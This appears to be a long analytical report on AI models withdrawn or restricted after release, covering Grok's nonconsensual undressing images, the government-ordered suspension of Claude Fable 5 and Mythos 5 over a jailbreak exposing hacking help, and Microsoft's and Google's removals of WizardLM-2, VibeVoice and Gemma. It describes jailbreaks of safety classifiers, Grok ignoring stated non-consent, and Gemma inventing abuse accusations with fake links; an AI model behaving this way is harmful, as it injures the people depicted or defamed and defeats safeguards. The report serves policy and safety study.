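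On 14 January X announced that it had stopped Grok's public account from editing real people into revealing clothing, including for paying users. It also promised to block such images in places where they are illegal, according to Channels TV's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026). In a statement quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the company's side said that Grok refuses to make anything illegal. It blamed unexpected results on "adversarial hacking" of prompts and said, "we fix the bug immediately". Musk called British moves against the service "any excuse for censorship".

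The new limits had gaps. Grok's public account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and the app and website still made sexual images in private. On the morning of 15 January, people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still make pictures of real people in swimwear. A reporter for The Verge uploaded photographs of himself, and Grok removed his clothes when asked. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* adds that this worked for free on the app, the website and the chatbot inside X.

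In early February nine Reuters reporters also got sexualised images from Grok, even after telling it that the people in them did not consent. *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (Reuters, 2026) covers a limited set of prompts, so it does not show how often this happened in ordinary use. It does cast doubt on the company's explanation, because the reporters told Grok openly about the lack of consent. The public account was by then producing fewer images, so the patch had worked best where the pictures had spread most widely, and much less well in private use.

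### What the regulators did

Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users. X introduced its first restriction just before that deadline. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Malaysia and Indonesia were the first countries to block Grok, and California announced an investigation on 14 January, the day of the second restriction. The timing suggests that outside pressure influenced X, but does not prove it. Some countries lifted their bans after the company introduced safety measures, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026).

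Ofcom is also investigating whether X updated its risk assessment before the feature appeared, and has not yet decided. British law requires a platform to do this before it makes a significant change, much as banking rules put validation before a model's first use.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, and X appears not to have done this properly for Grok. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, studied X's three annual reports and found that none of them assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". According to internal documents Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X's service or closely enough connected to it to belong in the reports, but the European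 Commission has not yet ruled on this.

The Commission began its investigation on 26 January, and Britain's privacy regulator followed on 3 February. Formal decisions have taken much longer than the changes to Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content on 14 October so that it could finish sooner, and that it had not issued provisional findings. The Commission's case was still undecided in early December. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A fine might discourage another careless launch, but it would come long after people had made these pictures.

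Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that the Act let the regulator investigate images shared on X but not the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service. From 6 February, British law made it an offence to create intimate images without consent or to ask for them. The EU's ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect at the start of December 2026.

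### Why one company acted sooner

Both companies could change their models at any time. OpenAI altered its system prompt on the day it decided the update was unacceptable. X could also limit one group of users, or one kind of image, without shutting Grok down. Most of the delay therefore came from noticing the problem and deciding to act.

X knew about the complaints by 3 January at the latest, five days before its first restriction. By the New York Times' lower estimate, Grok was posting an average of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, or about a million over five days. The daily number varied, so a million is only a rough estimate of how many images an earlier restriction could have prevented.

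The companies also placed the blame differently. OpenAI accepted that its model was at fault, so a rollback was the obvious response. X first blamed the people making the requests, which implied that suspending their accounts was enough. The complaints came from different groups too. Flattery annoyed many of ChatGPT's own users, whom OpenAI wanted to keep. Many Grok users were getting the pictures they had asked for, and the people harmed were those in the photographs, who might not have used Grok at all.

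OpenAI responded more quickly, but it did not always put safety ahead of usage. It launched the update because trial users liked it, then went back to a version with a similar fault rather than lose improvements in other areas. In both cases, managers had information they did not act on, as JPMorgan's managers did in 2012.

Neither company could undo what its model had already produced. On 5 January, one woman wrote "Immediately delete this" on X about a sexualised picture of herself. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found that 29% of the sexualised images of minors in its sample remained accessible after the restrictions, according to Particle's *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. X could delete those posts, but not copies that people had saved or shared elsewhere.

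## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

OpenAI and X decided for themselves when to change a model that was causing harm. In June 2026 the US government forced that decision on Anthropic, which withdrew its two most capable models three days after releasing them. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a flaw must be before a developer should withdraw a widely used model from all users.

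Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the model as better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations in its Project Glasswing, which use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safety classifiers redirected risky cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older, less capable model.

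According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, outside companies and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours before launch trying to get past the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, though the British institute had made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic warned at launch that it could probably not make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive to produce, and to detect and stop the ones that worked. Unlike JPMorgan, which had left its review unfinished, Anthropic had completed its planned checks when an outsider found something new.

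### From release to withdrawal

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also sells access to its models. Its researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that led it to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak and said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

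Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down in a 1 p.m. call, with no details of the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States.

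Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m. Its other models stayed available. Although the order was about foreigners, Lutnick apparently wanted a complete withdrawal. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) describes a call that night in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised that the models would have to go offline and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

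Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend, but by the following Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick let the company restore Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organisations, while Fable 5 stayed offline. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number of organisations at more than 100, made up of US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide from 1 July. Anthropic continued to negotiate access to Mythos 5 for its other partners.

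### The patch and the government's tests

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Fable 5 tells users when it has blocked a request and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

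The 99% figure covers one technique. Four weeks after the relaunch, the research group FAR.AI published a broader test, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. It found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 below an estimated $14,000, while two competing models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could each be jailbroken for under $300. Fable 5's safeguards were therefore strong by industry standards, but a test made after the patch cannot show how much the patch contributed.

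Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". A US official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency had judged Anthropic's first changes not good enough, which led to further fixes. Anthropic and the government each had their own conduct to defend, but both accounts may be true, since safeguards can be stronger than any competitor's and still let through something the testers want blocked.

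Anthropic had also prepared for investigations after release. To study and counter new jailbreaks, it required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, including data from business customers, and admitted that this carried "real costs" with them. Only such records can show whether anybody else used a technique before the developer learned of it. Engineers can also use the real requests in them to test a new classifier. On the night of the withdrawal, Anthropic said nobody had told it of a worrying jailbreak that had led to harm, which is weaker evidence than a completed search of the records would be.

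### What the suspension achieved

Anthropic tested whether other models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, all found the same weaknesses despite being less capable. All eight models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the single weakness. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could therefore have got the same help elsewhere, and nobody could withdraw the copies of Kimi K2.7 that people had already downloaded.

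This result obviously suited Anthropic, but it has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Moussouris's view carries more weight than the letter here because she had seen the report.

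The comparison with weaker models settles only part of the argument, because officials were worried about what the model could do if someone got past its classifiers. One told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they had not passed the bar set by Mythos. Someone may be able to extend a method that has got past the classifiers once, and with this model the next result might be much worse. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. It sets its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it believed Amazon's researchers had only got the model to answer requests within that margin.

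Testers need time to check whether a technique goes further. The most convincing case for the suspension is that it removed the risk while they worked and put pressure on Anthropic to improve its first fix. There is no evidence that the suspension prevented an attack.

Anthropic might have gained the same time with a smaller step. Fable 5 could already pass risky requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could have had it pass on nearly all software security work until the new classifier was ready. This would have relied on the kind of classifier that Amazon's researchers had just got past, although a much broader rule is harder to evade. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no trusted process for assessing such risks and no proportionate remedies, so officials use blunt ones.

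The jailbreak also does not explain why Mythos 5 was suspended. Amazon's technique got past Fable 5's safeguards, but vetted partners already had access to Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards. Officials were also worried about who those partners were. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to the earlier Mythos model and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The order was probably a response to both concerns, which would explain why Mythos 5 came back first, and only for organisations on an approved list.

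### What finding justifies a withdrawal?

Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", by which it meant withdrawing the model. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak, so a rule that one such finding is enough for withdrawal would halt nearly all new releases. But it said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

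The government has explained itself mostly through individual officials and advisers. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that, according to David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, a trusted partner had demonstrated the jailbreak, and Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks described the result as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. So part of the complaint was about how Anthropic responded, regardless of how severe the jailbreak was.

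Anthropic's earlier warnings that the first Mythos model was too dangerous for general release also counted against the company. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who said that Anthropic "wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand". This is a fair point about the model's abilities, but it does not show that Amazon's technique unlocked them.

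In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Only about a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and Lutnick's letter, so any evaluation of this particular technique must have been quick, unless officials relied mainly on what they already knew about the model.

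### The legal basis

Export controls usually restrict goods and technical knowledge that leave the country. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company it now needs a licence for something. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, this letter was new in its breadth, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

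The letter cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a power to place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second is a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about those services, but it knows of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

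A harder problem is whether using a hosted model counts as an export, since the weights never leave the provider's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the same bureau advised companies that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would hardly have been necessary if the government already had this power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible defence that access transfers some of the technology because it enables distillation. It finds this unconvincing because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude programs in machine-readable form, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from them. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and calls the legal authority "plausible". He thinks the rules fit weights best,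 but a control on weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees and left ordinary users with access.

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to bring the controls back. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick named no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. A developer in the same position would still not know which findings are serious enough to trigger controls.

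### What it cost customers

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. It relies on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (The Next Web, 2026) quotes its claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". A company seeking a court order has reason to use strong words, and Fable 5 had been available for only three days before the suspension, so Legion must have relied on earlier models until its release. Legion's more specific complaint was that it could not regain the competitive ground it lost during the suspension. The government lifted the controls a week later through negotiations with Anthropic.

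The withdrawal also interrupted safety work. The Next Web reports that the UK's AI Security Institute was evaluating the models when it lost access to them. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own software had to stop for at least two weeks. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, argues that an order meant to stop cyberattacks hurt the people who defend against them. Attackers and defenders could both still use other models, so each side lost whatever advantage Mythos 5 had over the next best tool.

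Many business contracts did not cover a suspension like this. Suppliers usually compensate customers for short technical faults, and a very long interruption may let a customer end the contract. According to Spencer Fane, the 18-day suspension was longer than the faults usually compensated but not long enough to end a contract. The firm advises companies that depend on one model to agree in advance how quickly their supplier must move them to another. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues had recommended agreeing on fallbacks of this kind.

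These examples show the kinds of losses that occurred, but not their total. The losses were probably much smaller than they would have been six months later, because customers had little time to build products around Fable 5 and could go back to Opus 4.8, which they had been using the week before. By contrast, people had been relying on GPT-4o for more than a year when OpenAI removed it without notice.

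### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic concluded that developers and governments had no common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It began work on a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early draft at the start of July. The draft scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, combines four measures into a score from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

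| Measure | High score | Low or zero score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Expert-level results, or much faster work for experts | Existing tools can do the same |
| Breadth: how many targets and kinds of attack it works on | One technique works on many | It works on a single weakness |
| Ease of weaponisation: how much effort an attack then takes | It works on the first or second try | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
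| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can learn the technique | It is public or easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero there ends the assessment and puts the jailbreak at level 0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner can detect it. The scale therefore measures marginal risk, meaning what a jailbreak adds to existing tools.

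If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would also be at level 0. Officials who feared that somebody could extend the technique might not accept that score. The draft partly allows for their concern because assessors may raise a score, but never lower it, when they think the formula underestimates the danger. One reason to raise it is that the developer has no near-term fix. This is the closest the draft comes to a test for withdrawal, because a developer that can patch a fault within days has less reason to remove the model.

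However, the draft does not set a level at which a developer should withdraw a model. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin introducing "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it has confirmed the severity. The scale could give both sides a common way to rate jailbreaks in the next dispute, but they would still have to agree on who assigns the scores and what to do in response.

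There is little sign so far that others have adopted the scale. In September Anthropic wrote that it had found no "critical-severity" jailbreak of its newest safeguards. The phrase matches the name of the scale's top level, which suggests that Anthropic uses the scale. Anthropic also opened a reporting programme for jailbreaks of Fable 5 related to hacking. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises this programme because anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, but notes that most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from such programmes. Companies that do not collect these reports are unlikely to score them on a common scale.

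### Later changes to the safeguards

Anthropic's next patches mostly loosened its safeguards. At launch it had blocked almost all biology requests to Fable 5, because refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. On 7 August it replaced that classifier with a more precise one. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's tests, the change reduced the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. The new classifier still blocked work such as virology and drug design. One advantage of hosting a model is that the developer can start with restrictions that are too broad and relax them as it learns more.

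Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) and changed its rules on hacking. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the new model may help users find weaknesses in software but not write code to exploit them. The company expected programmers using its coding tool to have about 60% fewer interruptions per session. Less than three months after the suspension, anyone could therefore ask openly for most of what Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak to get. Only the exploit code, which the report had shown in one case, was still prohibited.

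Anthropic also relaxed its data retention rule. Until a new system is ready, eligible business customers can use Fable 5.1 without Anthropic keeping their data. The new system will store the records on servers the customer controls, and the customer will carry out any human review by default. If someone reports another jailbreak, Anthropic may need its customers' help to find out who has already used the jailbreak.

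## Open models withdrawn after release: WizardLM-2, VibeVoice and Gemma

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone within five hours of receiving the government's letter. Microsoft and Google have also withdrawn models after release, but those models had open weights, and other people already had copies. In April 2024 Microsoft deleted the language model WizardLM-2 because its researchers had missed a required test. In September 2025 it removed much of the speech model VibeVoice because of misuse, and that autumn Google took its Gemma model off one of its websites after a US senator complained. The problems at all three companies became known after release, whereas OpenAI and Moonshot finished their reviews of gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights.

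### WizardLM-2 and the missed test

A team at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing published WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 (16 April in some accounts). The team announced three sizes, the largest with 141 billion weights and the smallest with about 7 billion. It made those two by further training models from the French company Mistral AI. In the team's own comparisons, people rated the largest only slightly below a recent version of OpenAI's GPT-4.

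Microsoft required approval from its Deployment Safety Board before any model was published. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) quotes a report in The Information that the board tests whether a model can carry out harmful tasks such as creating violent or disturbing content. The researchers did not submit WizardLM-2 to the board and were evidently able to publish it anyway, so the rule depended on researchers remembering to follow it.

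Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2 within hours. The team apologised on X in a post that Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024) reproduces. The team said it had not released a model for months, was unfamiliar with the new release process and had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks how often a model produces insults, threats and similar text. It said it was completing the test quickly.

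By then several people had downloaded the weights and re-uploaded them to GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could now effectively remove the model from the internet. Microsoft declined to comment.

That prediction has held up so far. One copy of the largest version, alpindale's *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, was still downloaded 9,808 times in one month of 2026. Ollama, a company that distributes models for people to run on their own computers, had counted about 308,000 downloads of WizardLM-2 by roughly January 2025, about 365,000 that spring, and more than 615,000 later. At least 300,000 of these downloads therefore came more than eight months after Microsoft withdrew the model. There were fewer users than downloads, because one person can download a model many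 times.

Somebody also altered the model to refuse fewer requests. Featherless (2024), a company that runs open models for customers, lists this version with a date of 23 May 2024, less than six weeks after the original release. Other companies sold access to the unaltered model. OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2024), a page on a service that passes requests to many hosts, shows that none of them has offered the model since 18 November 2026. Commercial access therefore continued for about two and a half years after Microsoft withdrew the model.

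### What the missed test might have found

OctoAI, which ran open models for paying customers, was one of the first companies to host WizardLM-2. Microsoft withdrew the model just after OctoAI put it on its servers. OctoAI kept hosting it, labelled "experimental", and arranged a toxicity test with Vijil, a company that sells such tests.

Vijil sent 9,900 provocative prompts to the model and used a separate model to detect toxic replies. It ran the same test on Mixtral 8x22B, the Mistral model that Microsoft's researchers had started from, and on Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, a smaller and very popular open model. The table shows the share of each model's replies that passed.

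| Kind of prompt (number) | WizardLM-2 8x22B | Mixtral 8x22B | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a text (2,850) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial attacks (50) | 96.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Flirtation (1,000) | 99.4% | 93.0% | 99.3% |
| Attacks on identity (1,000) | 100% | 86.8% | 99.0% |
| Insults (1,000) | 96.5% | 75.6% | 95.4% |
| Profanity (1,000) | 96.4% | 79.6% | 96.4% |
| Severe toxicity (1,000) | 97.4% | 79.8% | 96.8% |
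| Sexually explicit (1,000) | 99.3% | 93.7% | 99.5% |
| Threats (1,000) | 100% | 96.6% | 100% |
| Average of the nine rates | 98.3% | 89.5% | 98.5% |

WizardLM-2 failed on about 110 prompts, while the model it came from failed on about 950. WizardLM-2 did about as well as Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, whose nine rates average 98.5%. OctoAI printed a lower total for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, 92.93%, which made WizardLM-2 look clearly better.

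On this evidence, the model Microsoft withdrew was much less toxic than the one it was built from, which Mistral had published a week earlier and which remained available. Releasing Microsoft's version probably added little risk, at least from offensive language.

The test provides limited evidence. Vijil looked for offensive text, not whether the model would help with something dangerous, which the Deployment Safety Board may have checked. It tried only 50 adversarial prompts, and WizardLM-2 failed two of them while the other models failed none. OctoAI was also selling access to the model, and had started before it had any results.

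Microsoft appears never to have published its own results or re-released the model. A later list of the WizardLM Team's models on Hugging Face leaves out WizardLM-2, and by May 2025 the team had left for the Chinese company Tencent, according to *Tencent hires WizardLM team, a Microsoft AI group with an odd history*.

This was a missed opportunity, because a published result could still have helped the people who held copies. They could have used the model with more confidence if it had passed, and companies hosting it would have known what to filter if it had failed. Microsoft's silence may also have made the model more attractive. OctoAI noticed a surge of interest after the withdrawal, with Reddit users clamouring for a model they presumed was toxic.

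### VibeVoice and the misuse of cloned voices

Microsoft published VibeVoice-TTS on 25 August 2025. The model reads a script aloud in up to four voices, for up to 90 minutes, and can imitate a person's voice from a recording. There were two versions, 1.5B and Large.

Microsoft withdrew part of VibeVoice about ten days after its release. The notice on the project page, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), mentions "instances where the tool was used in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" but does not describe them. The model's documentation had prohibited imitating real people without their recorded consent and passing off generated speech as genuine, so the misuse was probably of this kind. GitCode's *VibeVoice-TTS*, a copy of another Microsoft document, replaces the installation instructions with a stronger explanation, "Disabled due to widespread misuse."

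Accounts of the removal differ by a day. According to the timeline in brenth82's copy of *VibeVoice* (2025), users made a backup on 4 September, after Microsoft had taken down the code and the models. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, another copy, dates the removal to 5 September and says that somebody had uploaded the whole Large version the day before. In both accounts, other people had a full copy by about the time Microsoft acted.

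| Part of the release | On Microsoft's own pages | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the Large version | Removed | Available in several copies |
| Weights of the 1.5B version | Still available about a year later | Also copied |
| Code for producing speech | Removed | Restored by users from a backup |
| Online demonstration | Disabled | Copies of the demonstration scripts remain |

Model weights can't be used without code to run them, so removing the code made the model harder to use for a while. But users had made the code available again by the time Microsoft published its notice, or very soon after. KDnuggets' tutorial *Beginner's Guide to VibeVoice* advises readers who find the official page incomplete to look for a community copy. A developer, Bezzam, later adapted the Large version to a widely used software library, so people who already have the library need less special code.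 Running the model became easier over time because anyone who found a way to do it could publish the solution for others.

Microsoft left the smaller version, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, in place, and its files were still available about a year after the company uploaded them. Like the Large version, it can imitate a voice from a recording, and it can generate longer audio, up to 90 minutes compared with 45. Microsoft did not explain in its notice why it treated the two versions differently. The company may have seen little point in deleting files that others had already copied, although this was also true of the Large version.

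In December 2025, Microsoft's notice said the company had disabled the page "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible", according to ivanrdg's copy of *VibeVoice* (2025). Microsoft could not meet that condition for copies already made. By March 2026, the notice said only that the company had removed the code.

The documentation for VibeVoice also lists three safeguards: a spoken statement that AI generated the recording, an inaudible watermark, and a log of requests to help detect abuse. AEmotion Studio describes all three as built into the weights and preserved in its copy. That cannot be true of the log, because a downloaded copy sends back no record of its use. Microsoft could keep such a log for a demonstration on its own servers, but it has switched the demonstration off. The spoken statement and the watermark may survive in a copy, though a user who controls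 the weights and the code can try to remove them.

### Fewer voices in the next release

Microsoft published a new speech model, VibeVoice-Realtime, on 3 December 2025. It starts speaking about 0.3 seconds after receiving text and supports one speaker at a time. The company had also changed how users choose a voice.

To imitate a voice, the model needs a recording converted into a numerical form called an embedding. A component called an acoustic tokenizer does the conversion. For the new model, Microsoft converted a selection of voices itself and published only the embeddings. It withheld the tokenizer "to avoid users creating embedding on their own", according to the documentation on Hugging Face's *VibeVoice* page. AEmotion Studio counts 25 voices in the complete set. Anyone who wants a different voice has to ask Microsoft's team.

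This is a stronger safeguard than the earlier rules against impersonation, which depended on users obeying them, because users of the new model lack a part needed for the misuse. Microsoft also regains some of the control a provider has over a hosted model, since it can review each request for a new voice and refuse it. A skilled team might manage to build a substitute, but the casual user who misused the first model probably would not.

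The restriction does not seem to have deterred many people. In 2026, the collection page for Microsoft's *VibeVoice* showed about 649,000 downloads for the new model and 35,000 for the 1.5B version. The new model is smaller and faster, which may explain most of the difference, and the figures exclude copies on other pages. Still, many people evidently wanted a speech model and did not need it to clone voices. If Microsoft had withheld the same component in August, it could have met much of this demand without making the misuse so easy.

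A review before publication might well have led to that decision. The documentation already listed impersonation for ransom and for getting past voice checks among the forbidden uses, so Microsoft had foreseen the danger and relied on a written rule. In the ten days after release, it learned how readily people would break that rule. Applying that lesson protected people from misuse of the new model but not of the old one.

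### Gemma and the invented accusation

Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models for developers to build on. In autumn 2025 it also offered Gemma in AI Studio, a website where people can try Google's models by typing questions.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, raised Gemma with a Google representative at a Senate hearing. According to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), the model had invented news articles that linked her and the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to false allegations of child abuse. When somebody then asked Gemma whether anyone had accused Blackburn of rape, it made up an accusation of sexual misconduct during a 1987 election campaign and added links as evidence. Blackburn wrote to Google that there had been no such accusation, that the campaign took place in 1998, and that the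 links led to error pages or unrelated articles.

Google removed Gemma from AI Studio at the start of November. Its explanation, reported in Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025), did not mention the letter directly. Google said it had seen non-developers asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, a use it had never intended. Developers could still reach Gemma through the API.

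Removing Gemma from AI Studio made sense if the main danger was that members of the public would take its answers for facts. Developers who test a model through an API are more likely to know that language models make things up. But developers can also put Gemma into apps for the public. The users of those apps may know no more about this problem than visitors to AI Studio did, and Google cannot see what they ask.

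Blackburn made much the same objection. By her account, Google replied that hallucinations are unavoidable in all language models and that taking Gemma out of AI Studio reduced the risk enough. In a second letter, Blackburn (2025) answered that developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of apps and tools, and that the removal did "nothing to prevent" them from continuing. She wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma. That is probably the number of downloads, including many repeats, but the number of copies is very large either way.

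She was right about the copies, but her remedy would not have affected them either. She told Google to shut its models down completely until it could control them, which Google could have done only on its own servers. It could have withdrawn the API and taken the weights off its official pages, which would have stopped new users from getting the models unless they looked elsewhere. Any of the hundreds of apps she mentioned that ran their own copies would have kept working.

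Blackburn also pointed out that Gemini, Google's main hosted model, did not invent crimes when asked the same question. She took this as proof that Google could have prevented the harm. It is fair evidence that Google knew how to do better in some of its products, but it does not show that the same methods would work for Gemma. Gemini is much larger, and Google can screen its answers because it hosts the model. Google could perhaps have trained Gemma to decline questions about crimes by named people. That would help with the next version and with existing apps whose developers chose to update.

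### What slows the spread of copies

Microsoft and Google could change what was on their own pages and servers and what they released next, but they had little influence over anything else. They also did not always use the control they had. Microsoft left the 1.5B weights online, and Google kept Gemma's API running.

Microsoft has since removed other models from its pages. It took down the image generator Mage-Flow around the end of July 2026, and a user who had saved the files uploaded them again. The notice in M-vdBerg's *Mage-Flow* warns that the copy "adds no safety review, no evaluation and no support". After Microsoft removed another image model, Lens, the software project SceneWorks, in *Lens (base)*, recovered its central weights from another group's repackaged version. Microsoft's reasons for these removals are unclear and may have had nothing to do with safety. But the Lens recovery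 shows that a model can survive even when nobody has kept the original files in their original form.

A developer owns whatever rights exist in its model's weights and can in principle ask a website to remove copies that break the licence. Microsoft gave up most of that power when it released WizardLM-2 under the Apache 2.0 licence and VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which both let anyone copy, change and redistribute the material. Deleting the official page does not cancel that permission, and the people who keep copies of VibeVoice and Mage-Flow openly rely on this.

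VibeVoice's documentation says that Microsoft has not licensed the model for impersonation, but the MIT licence contains no such restriction, so the company might find the rule hard to enforce. A stricter licence, such as one that allowed only research and that the developer could end by giving notice, would provide better grounds for asking websites and commercial hosts to stop offering the model. Companies with a reputation to protect would probably comply, but a fraudster who clones voices is already breaking the law and is unlikely to worry about a licence.

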